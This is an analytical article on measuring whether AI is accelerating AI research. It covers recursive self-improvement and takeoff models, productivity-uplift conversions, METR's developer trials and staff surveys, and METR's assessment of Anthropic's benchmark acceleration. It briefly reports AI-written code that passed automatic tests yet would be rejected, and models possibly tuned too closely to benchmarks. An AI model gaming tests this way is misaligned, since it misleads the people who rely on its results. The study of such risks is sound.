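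A good reply to the first two points is that researchers may have made such fast progress because each new generation of chips let them look for ideas at a scale nobody had tried. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that pretraining methods improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones, which is less than half as fast when measured in doublings. Cunningham and colleagues take this as conclusive evidence against the usual assumption that a better method helps equally at every scale. They also describe an extreme case in which a method helps only up to the amount of computing power available. A company with 100 units of computing power would then double its AI's capability by improving its methods from 50 to 100, but would gain nothing by improving them from 100 to 1,000 until it bought more chips.

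AI companies' spending suggests that they value experiments highly. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of released models, and most of the rest for experiments. But human researchers were scarce and expensive then, and a company might use its chips differently if research labour became almost free.

An experiment inside a company could do much more to settle the dispute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress, though they admit this would be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI labour instead of people. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more they could achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

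### Is there a threshold to cross?

Yudkowsky's comparison with the Chicago pile suggests that a self-improving AI would cross a critical point and then behave quite differently. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models this idea with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. The number is how much extra research a small improvement in AI makes possible, divided by how much harder it makes the next improvement. If the number is above 1, improvements build on one another from one generation of AI to the next, and if it is below 1, their effects fade.

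Only the gains that survive testing and get into the next model count. A company whose AI is brilliant at research but whose checks are slow could therefore be below the threshold, while a company with weaker AI and a smoother process is above it. In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing the ratio, because it speeds up the gains and the exhaustion of easy ideas equally. This means observers can't tell from the speed of progress alone whether the threshold has been crossed.

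A group of companies can also cross the threshold together. Suppose two companies each have a ratio of 0.8 alone and gain another 0.3 from the other's published papers, software and former employees. The ratio for the pair is then 1.1. Hanson argued in 2008 that useful insights spread through a large community of toolmakers. In this model, that spread makes the acceleration possible, though no single company gets far ahead of the others.

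The time it takes to build a new model also limits the speed. With a ratio of 1.2 and six months between generations, a small gain in capability takes almost two years to double, however much research the company does between generations. Shorter training runs would raise this limit. Forethought points out that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to finish training sooner. For example, a 30-fold gain could make a run three times shorter and still leave a tenfold gain for a more capable model.

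The pace of progress changes only slightly as *r* crosses the threshold. When λ is 1, each doubling of software takes 1.4% longer than the last if *r* is 0.98, and 1.4% less time if *r* is 1.02. No realistic measurement could distinguish the two cases over a few doublings.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has long argued that no sharp threshold separates ordinary automation from takeoff, the period in which AI progress becomes extremely fast. He sees no special reason for machines to master improving AI long before the many other things people do, and thinks they will probably surpass people at many of those first. He expects machines to take over some parts of AI research while people keep contributing to the rest, so research will speed up gradually, though over years rather than decades. He thinks the returns will already be high enough for acceleration well before takeoff. On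 this view, the best guide to the speed of takeoff is the pace of AI progress while people are still driving it, combined with ordinary models of economic growth.

Even so, takeoff would not be slow by everyday standards. Christiano gives a reasonable chance to a fast takeoff, in which the world economy doubles within one year before it has ever doubled within four. Doubling now takes about 23 years. He thinks takeoff is very unlikely to last only weeks or come from a small team. In 2022 he made the testable prediction that by the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems should be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, and more likely about a trillion.

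Researchers closer to Yudkowsky's view answer that science often moves in sudden steps, as when a new idea opens up a field. Humans didn't have to evolve separately for physics, chemistry and biology, and developed all of them within a few centuries. An AI that learned to do real science might likewise gain many abilities at about the same time. This argument relies on a jump in what AI can do, which could happen at any value of *r*, so an estimate of *r* can't refute it.

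The weakest part of Christiano's argument may be the assumption that AI won't become good at AI research much earlier than at other work. AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, as it can for much of programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues model a case in which AI keeps getting better at making AI software more efficient while its usefulness in the rest of the economy lags, perhaps for lack of data. They consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. If they are right, AI research could speed up a great deal before the economic signs Christiano expects appear.

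## How faster researchers become faster progress

AI can make researchers much faster while the models they build improve only a little faster. Writing code is only part of a researcher's job, experiments also need compute, and some AI progress comes from larger training runs rather than better software. At each stage, the parts that AI hasn't sped up limit the gain. Even a modest acceleration in model improvement may therefore mean that researchers' daily work has changed enormously.

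### When AI does part of the work

The work still left to people limits how fast a project can go. If AI instantly does a share *f* of the work, only 1 − *f* of the original time remains, so the whole goes

1/(1 − *f*)

times as fast. At *f* = 0.5 this is 2, and at *f* = 0.9 it is 10.

The share *f* is measured by the time the work used to take, and is easy to confuse with other shares, such as the share of code AI writes. Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's new code, but if coding used to take up half of an engineer's time, *f* is only about 0.4 and the engineer works 1.7 times as fast.

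Handing work to an AI also takes time, because someone has to explain the task and check the result. If explaining and checking take half as long as doing the work by hand, an AI that handles 90% of a project makes the researcher 1.8 times as fast, instead of the ten times as fast they would be if those steps took no time. The checking is often necessary. METR's *Notes* include a finding from March 2026 that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

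At Anthropic, the work people still do already seems to limit how fast work gets done. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that by August 2026, employees' AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical staff half their working week. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person.

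The same thing happens elsewhere. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data that the analytics firm Faros AI collected on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output.

### What eight times as much code implies

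The formula treats the mix of work as fixed, but people do more of a task when it takes less time. Kwa (2026) allows for this, starting from the eightfold rise in code per engineer that Anthropic has reported. Kwa is a researcher at METR, where not everyone agrees with the analysis.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double the output of both. Code output has risen eightfold, so the proportions can't be fixed. Kwa's basic model instead multiplies the two kinds of work together:

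research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

With eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

This result hardly depends on how well code can replace other work, as the table shows.

| Code as a substitute for other work | Implied speedup in coding | Time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (elasticity 0.5) | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75-fold |
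| Middling (elasticity 1) | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83-fold |
| Good (elasticity 2) | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91-fold |

If code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers would have moved time out of coding, so they could produce eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast. That would also have freed many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, they would have moved time into coding, and a much smaller speedup would explain the same output. The two effects nearly cancel at an eightfold increase, but wouldn't at a twofold or fiftyfold increase.

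The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, though it adds that it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write. AI may use more lines to do the same job. Kwa roughly estimates 1.83 times as many, which would cut the real increase in code to 4.4-fold. Researchers also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for watching their agents work. If AI speeds up such low-stakes code much more than important code, the gain in research falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. With both corrections, it is about 2.

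Kwa's model also assumes that AI helps only with code, which lowers its estimate. If AI made other work just 1.3 times as productive, the gain would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5. On balance, a count of code probably overstates the gain in research, and the raw eightfold figure certainly does if taken as a measure of that gain.

### Cotra's conversion

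METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's own contribution. Soon afterward, in November 2026, Ajeya Cotra, another METR researcher who did not take part in the assessment, published *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works backward from the assessment's conclusion, asking how much faster the researchers must be working if it is right.

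The first step is to work out how much faster software progress must be for overall progress to double. An AI model's capability depends on the compute used to train it multiplied by how much the software gets out of each unit of compute, so the growth rates of the two add up. According to *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, about two-thirds of AI progress comes from software and one-third from larger training runs. If the old pace was three units a year, two came from software and one from compute. Doubling the pace makes it six units a year. If compute still supplies one, software has to supply five, which is 2.5 times as much as before. If software used to supply only half of all progress, software progress would have to be three times as fast.

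Cotra gets about 2.5 to 3 for this step and widens it to 2 to 3, because the doubling is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it. The calculation assumes that training compute keeps growing at its old rate. If Anthropic had also doubled the growth rate of its training compute, compute would supply two of the six units, and software would only have to improve twice as fast.

The second step calculates how much more labour a given increase in software progress requires. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so that software progress rises with the square root of each. If compute stays fixed, doubling software progress takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much, which gives the labour uplift of 4 to 9.

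The square root is a convenient guess. The next table gives the labour uplift needed to make software progress 2.5 times as fast under other assumptions. Redwood Research estimates the exponent for labour at 0.55, but considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible.

| How labour and experiments combine | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|
| Labour matters more (exponent 0.7) | 3.7 |
| Good substitutes (elasticity 2) | 4.7 |
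| Equal weight (Cotra) | 6.3 |
| Labour matters less (exponent 0.3) | 21 |
| Poor substitutes (elasticity 0.5) | impossible |

The bottom row is impossible because a shortage of experiments would cap the gain at twofold, a limit that Whitfill and Wu could not rule out. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* also said the main constraint was the time it takes to run experiments, and one described a backlog of experiments already waiting for chips. But if extra labour has made software progress 2.5 times as fast at Anthropic, labour and experiments can't be such poor substitutes for each other there.

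The size of the doubling matters just as much. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's range for it is a factor of about 1.3 to 3. If two-thirds of progress comes from software, and labour and compute have equal weights, the low end requires labour uplift by a factor of about 2 and the high end a factor of 16.

In the third step, Cotra accounts for researchers now using up the easy ideas faster. Hiring continues at much the same rate as before, so AI has to multiply researchers' work by a growing factor just to keep progress at its new speed. Cotra thinks the uplift may need to be about 10 after several months, though substantially more or less is plausible.

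This adjustment could be much too small. Suppose software efficiency used to triple every year and has now improved at 2.5 times that pace for six months. If the returns to research, *r*, are 3, the required uplift rises from 6.3 to about 11, close to Cotra's figure. If *r* is 1, it rises to more than 30. At that value, a labour uplift that grew from 6.3 to 10 would sustain the new pace for less than two months. So either the returns are well above 1, or AI's contribution is more recent than the acceleration, or something other than researchers' work has helped. If ideas were not getting harder to find, the third step would be unnecessary and 6.3 would be enough.

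A labour uplift of 10 means that each researcher reads, thinks, writes and does everything else ten times as fast. Cotra stresses that this is worth far more than having ten times as many staff, who would have to divide up the work, keep one another informed and wait for one another's results. Cotra doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

### Other conversions

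Redwood Research had already made a similar calculation in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model. With an exponent of 0.55 for labour and two-thirds of progress from software, the formula is

overall progress = ⅔ × (labour uplift)^0.55 + ⅓

where 1 is the pace without AI's help. It leaves out the faster exhaustion of easy ideas.

| Labour uplift | Software progress | Overall progress |
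|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

In the second row, which uses Kwa's basic estimate, an eightfold rise in code becomes a 2.8-fold rise in researchers' output, a 1.8-fold rise in the pace of software progress and a 1.5-fold rise in the pace of AI progress overall. Someone who saw only the finished models would be looking for a 50% increase in the pace of progress.

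Kwa stops at the third of these four figures and concludes that doubling progress would require a labour uplift of about 3.5. Redwood Research puts the required uplift at 5.3 because it also counts the one-third of progress that comes from larger training runs. A model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about 8. In April, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity, and the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times as much, an uplift of about 40. In Redwood Research's formula, that would mean an exponent of only 0.25 for labour.

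Redwood Research was very sceptical of this and asked Anthropic to publish the model behind it. One innocent explanation is that the fourfold figure did not measure labour uplift in the strict sense. If staff say "four times" when the real factor is about 1.5, a survey answer of 40 might correspond to a true uplift of about 5.

### The developer trials

The most direct way to measure uplift is to randomly allow AI for some tasks and forbid it for others. METR ran such a trial between February and June 2025. The models it tested are long out of date, but the trial still affects how people read later estimates.

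*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by METR with 16 experienced programmers. They worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve, and had spent an average of five years on their project. Each listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Most of those who used it worked in Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and chose Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

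They expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning specialists a cut of 38%.

Screen recordings showed that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects, the size of those projects and the unreliability of the AI.

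The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer than others, and misjudged only the effect of AI. Counting lines of code would also have misled them. They wrote 47% more lines for each hour of work they had forecast when they could use AI, so the slower condition would have looked more productive.

The trial greatly understates how much AI helps researchers at a leading company in late 2026. The models were much weaker, fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before, and people who have worked on the same code for five years are among the hardest to help. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that the slowdown might not apply to other settings or later models. The gap between the believed and measured effects of AI may have held up better. As of May 2026, METR knew of no other study that had compared the two for the same people.

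### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By February 2026 it had data on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. *Vibe Coding* reports that the estimate for the original group was essentially unchanged, apparently because it mistakes an 18% saving for an 18% slowdown.

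METR (2026) calls these results only very weak evidence about the size of the speedup, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who participated said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

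A trial can miss a large speedup from AI if developers choose which tasks to submit. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up, and one task that takes 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 40 hours to 22. If the developer submits only the ten short tasks, the trial will find that AI makes no difference.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more of the people who disliked working without AI. Timing tasks also became harder, because a developer who starts an agent on one task and works on another while waiting can't easily say how long the first one took. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound for these developers, and that the bias will grow as AI improves, since better AI gives people more reason to avoid working without it.

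METR has considered shorter trials with higher pay, trials with fixed tasks, and trials in which each developer works either entirely with AI or entirely without it. The last design would stop developers from withholding particular tasks but would make recruitment even harder. METR researcher Amy Deng has also used 5,305 coding-agent transcripts from the organization's technical staff to estimate an upper bound on their gains. The transcripts show what the agents did, but not whether anyone would have done that work without AI.

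### What staff say about themselves

Asking people how much AI speeds them up is much cheaper, and a company can do it for models that nobody outside the company has used. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. Their median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable AI had made their work, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

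The two answers differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of two days. The work goes much faster, but without AI the researcher would have made a simple chart and lost very little. Value is the better measure of how AI affects the pace of AI research, but METR suspects that people asked about productivity tend to think of speed.

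Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower figures than any other group. METR also looked into seven people who had reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect the work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample also isn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

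Anthropic's published staff surveys have been less careful than METR's. The surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the survey behind it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small size and how Anthropic framed the questions. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic polled 130 people on its internal chat system and reported the fourfold gain, but published almost nothing about what it had asked.

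Redwood Research points out that "four times as productive" could mean several things. It could mean that employees would need four times as long to redo last week's work without AI, which exaggerates the gain because they would never have attempted some of that work without it. It could also mean that AI is as useful as having four times as many employees, or as having the same employees do everything four times as fast. Only the last of these is the labour uplift in Cotra's conversion. In April, Redwood Research guessed with low confidence that this uplift was about 1.55, and it thought that Anthropic employees who had considered the matter carefully would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

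Staff can also underestimate how much AI speeds them up. They compare their current work with their memory of working before AI, and they may not notice how a colleague's use of AI has helped them. METR recommends asking managers, who see the work of a whole team and decide how much to spend on AI. But the evidence so far suggests that self-reported estimates are usually too high.

By November 2026, according to Cotra, Anthropic staff informally estimated their gain from internal models at about 12. Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the required uplift of 10. The match is only modest support, because the conversion is so uncertain that an estimate of 5 or 20 would also have fit.

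Two comparisons give a rough sense of how exaggerated the figure of 12 could be. The developers in the 2025 trial thought AI had made them 25% faster when it had made them 16% slower, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error would reduce 12 to 8. In April, the staff figure was about 2.6 times Redwood Research's guess, and correcting for that gap would reduce 12 to 4.6. Neither correction is reliable for different people with far better tools. But in Redwood Research's formula, even an uplift of 4.6 would make AI progress 1.9 times as fast as it would be without AI, before allowing for easy ideas running out.

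## Measurements of whether AI progress has sped up

If AI is speeding up AI research, new models should be improving faster than they used to. Checking this requires scoring models from different dates on one scale and seeing whether the rate of improvement has increased. In 2026 METR did this for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, and concluded that they were improving about twice as fast as before. Public measurements also show a speedup, but it began in 2024, when AI could do much less research work, so it probably had a different cause.

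### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Anthropic could decline requests, and midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it split its compute between safety work and making models more capable. It also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

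*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR worked from Anthropic's records and scores and didn't test the unreleased models itself. METR put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date a model became available to most employees. Public release dates alone could mislead, because if a company shortened the wait between internal use and release, its progress would seem to speed up for a while even if its research hadn't.

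Most of the team judged that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. The judgement drew partly on the redacted evidence, and the part that outsiders can examine rests on one index, AECI.

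### How AECI puts models on one scale

No single benchmark works for a comparison over several years. The tests that suited models in 2023 are too easy for models in 2026, and the new tests would have defeated the old models completely. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Anthropic based AECI, gets around this by estimating how able each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time. Epoch AI gives a formula of this kind for a mathematics index that it scaled to match ECI:

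chance of a correct answer = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* (theta) is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets the question right half the time. If *a* is 0.1, a model whose ability is ten points above the difficulty gets it right 73% of the time, and one thirty points above gets it right 95% of the time. A computer looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Results from models tested on both an old test and a new one link the two tests, so models from 2023 and 2026 can be placed on the same scale even if no single test suits both.

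The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic mistakenly set a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, which made Anthropic's scores too high. This doesn't affect METR's comparison, because stretching or shifting every score in the same way leaves the ratio between two growth rates unchanged.

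The choice of tests in the index matters more. ECI combines 37 benchmarks. Todd couldn't get a clear account of how AECI differs, but guessed that it contains more programming and other multi-step tasks that use tools, while the top end of ECI depends more on mathematics.

A steady gain in AECI points per year roughly corresponds to a steady doubling time in measures such as the time horizon. A straight line on an AECI chart therefore indicates steady exponential growth, like that of a savings account with a fixed interest rate. A line that gets steeper indicates acceleration in the strict sense, with the doubling time getting shorter.

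The formula also explains why ability estimates are less reliable when models have nearly solved a benchmark. With *a* at 0.1, a rise from 50% to 51% correct adds 0.4 points to a model's estimated ability, but a rise from 98% to 99% adds 7 points. A few questions with wrong answer keys could change the estimate by that much. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to being solved.

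### Why the estimate could be 1.1 or 2.9

In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, puts the new trend on METR's chart at about 29 points a year (dprkay, 2026). That implies an earlier pace of about 15 points a year.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

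An assumption about difficulty can matter this much because it determines how much a point is worth. Suppose a company's best model scores 120, 135 and 164 in three successive Octobers. It gains 15 points in the first year and 29 in the second, so the speed of progress seems to have almost doubled. But if each point above 135 represents only half as much improvement as a point below it, the second year's gain is worth 14.5 of the earlier points, and progress has not sped up. Lewis (2026) argues more generally in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale like Celsius, on which each extra unit always means the same amount.

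The objection is a good reason not to rely heavily on the exact figure of 1.9, but a weaker reason to doubt any speedup, since even the lowest of METR's alternative figures is above 1.

### One company or the whole industry

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its progress before October 2025 look slower than it was and the figure of 1.9 too high. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The competitors' scores may then overstate their models' abilities, and the comparison that includes them could understate the speedup.

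A similar puzzle arose in April 2026 over Claude Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's index, Mythos seemed to represent about six months of progress in two months. An outside estimate on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) put it on the existing trend. A commenter pointed out to Todd that both figures came from the same Anthropic data. Someone had converted the scores to ECI to compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic had lagged on ECI, so Mythos was a large step for the company even though it was in line with the industry's trend.

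A company can grow faster than the leaders by catching up, without any feedback loop. If the leading models improve by 20 points a year and a company that starts six points behind draws level within a year, it gains 26 points, or 1.3 times the leaders' pace. Once the gap is closed, catching up can't sustain that pace. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR listed Anthropic's comparatively slow earlier growth as a possible reason for an inflated estimate, along with models trained too closely to the tests.

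The lower figure is probably the better guide to AI progress as a whole, and the higher one to what changed inside Anthropic. Even a factor of 1.4 is a substantial speedup, equivalent to making about 17 months of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

### A jump, a new pace or a pace still rising

A company whose yearly gain doubles may have made one lucky jump, moved to a faster steady pace, or begun to speed up continuously. The table shows each of these cases for a company whose gain rises from 15 points a year to 30.

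| Months since the change | One 15-point jump after six months | New steady pace | Pace still rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| 8 | 25 | 20 | 17 |
| 12 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 24 | 45 | 60 | 90 |

The three paths differ enormously after two years, but METR had only one year of data. Telling them apart within that year depends on the scores between its start and end, where the gaps are only a few points and every score has its own error.

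Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos, with no other change in pace, fairly well. The unreleased models don't fit that pattern, because they kept improving at the faster rate after the jump. Adding the most recent ones raised the estimated speedup to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. A pace that was still rising would produce such an increase, but it could easily be noise, because it is small compared with the uncertainty interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

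dprkay redrew METR's chart with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one matched the scores quite well. Starting the new trend ten weeks later, to give researchers time to learn to use the model, raised the factor to 1.69. dprkay's own guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and only recently reached 2.

The chart also contains less information than one would expect from its number of data points. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public models and score within two points of them, from which dprkay infers that each pair shares an underlying model. Such a pair gives more information about the later stages of training than about the trend.

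The AECI data therefore fit a lasting increase in the rate of progress better than a single jump. They fit a new steady rate about as well as a rate that is still rising.

### Assigning a cause

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speedup, perhaps about 80%. It reached this figure by judgement, after looking at what else had changed, and calls it substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

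Training compute was the easiest alternative explanation to check. Anthropic trains each generation of models with much more compute than the last, which makes them better. But if compute keeps growing at the same rate, it adds about the same number of points each year, before and after October 2025, so it could explain the rise in the yearly total only if its growth had sped up.

Training compute would have to grow much faster than before to explain a change this large. If a third of the old 15 points a year came from compute, as Redwood Research's rough split implies, and other sources still supply 10 points, compute would have to supply 19 of the new 29 points instead of 5. If training compute used to grow 3.5-fold a year, it would now have to grow more than a hundredfold. METR saw Anthropic's figures and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

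A one-off increase is harder for outside observers to rule out. Todd noted in April that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. Such an increase in size could explain a jump in scores, but not the growth after it.

Like compute, hiring can't explain a change of pace if the workforce is growing at its usual rate. Two of the eleven researchers whom METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one called it probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and now try far more of them. A third preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted. The staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed.

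New training methods are the hardest cause to separate from the others, because nobody can measure their growth directly. A better post-training method may raise scores for a year and then produce no further gains. Researchers may also have found that method only because AI helped them test dozens of others.

METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in the speed-up in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. That timing fits a calculation by Todd, who used sceptical estimates of how much AI helped Anthropic's researchers in the spring and found that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2. An effect that small was not enough to explain Mythos, but later models could have had a larger one.

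#### Compute for experiments

METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the role of the compute that researchers use to test ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that when a company's researchers suddenly produce more ideas, the company has a strong reason to give them more chips for testing. Counting the growth in this compute separately reduces AI's share of the speedup to less than half.

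The reasoning starts from Redwood Research's model, in which software progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45. If both have grown by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting growth. Taking 55% of METR's 80% would leave 44% for AI. Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't depend on this particular equation.

The argument is plausible, but it rests more on Anthropic's incentives than on a measurement of what the company did. It also exposes a problem with dividing credit between labour and compute at all. Suppose both rise fourfold and each has an exponent of 0.5. Either increase alone would double progress, and together they quadruple it, from 1 to 4. Without the extra labour, progress would reach only 2, so labour seems responsible for two-thirds of the increase. By the same reasoning, compute seems responsible for two-thirds as well,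 and the shares add up to 133%.

Which share to use depends on the question. An estimate of what would happen if AI stopped helping should include any compute that Anthropic bought because AI made it worth buying. That compute should be left out when asking whether the loop could continue with a fixed number of chips, so Tadepalli's lower figure is closer to correct in that case.

People still do the most important work in either case. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life".

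#### Anthropic's own threshold

An Anthropic policy defines a point at which AI has dramatically accelerated the company's progress. In Cotra's summary, Anthropic reaches this point when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra reads METR's assessment as evidence that Anthropic has already passed this point. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed its early-warning threshold, though METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

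METR's factor of two has a different baseline from the policy's. METR compares the new pace with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a relatively slow stretch, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. The factor could well be lower when measured against that rate.

### The time-horizon record

Measurements of the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, cover a longer period and include models from many companies. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) measured how hard each task was by timing people with relevant expertise.

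In March 2025, METR estimated the doubling time at about seven months. It added that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024, but it had data on only six models. A revised set of tasks in early 2026 strengthened the evidence for a speed-up. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about that revision, reports a doubling time of about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and about three months for those from 2025 alone.

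In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time of AI time horizons at about 3.6 months. By then, the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3 times if they double every seven months.

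Measured in doublings, the newer pace is 1.9 times the older one. METR's estimate for Anthropic is also 1.9, but the two figures describe different events. Time horizons began to grow faster around the start of 2024, so most or all of METR's slow baseline period for Anthropic came after that change.

The two records are hard to reconcile. If time horizons had doubled every three and a half months until October 2025 and their growth had then sped up by a factor of 1.9, they would now double in less than two months. With the industry-wide factor of 1.4, they would double in two and a half months. METR's latest figure matches neither. One possible reason is that a trend fitted over a longer period would hide a recent change. Another is that METR's chart covers public models, while the clearest signs of a lasting speedup in AECI came from models that Anthropic hadn't released.

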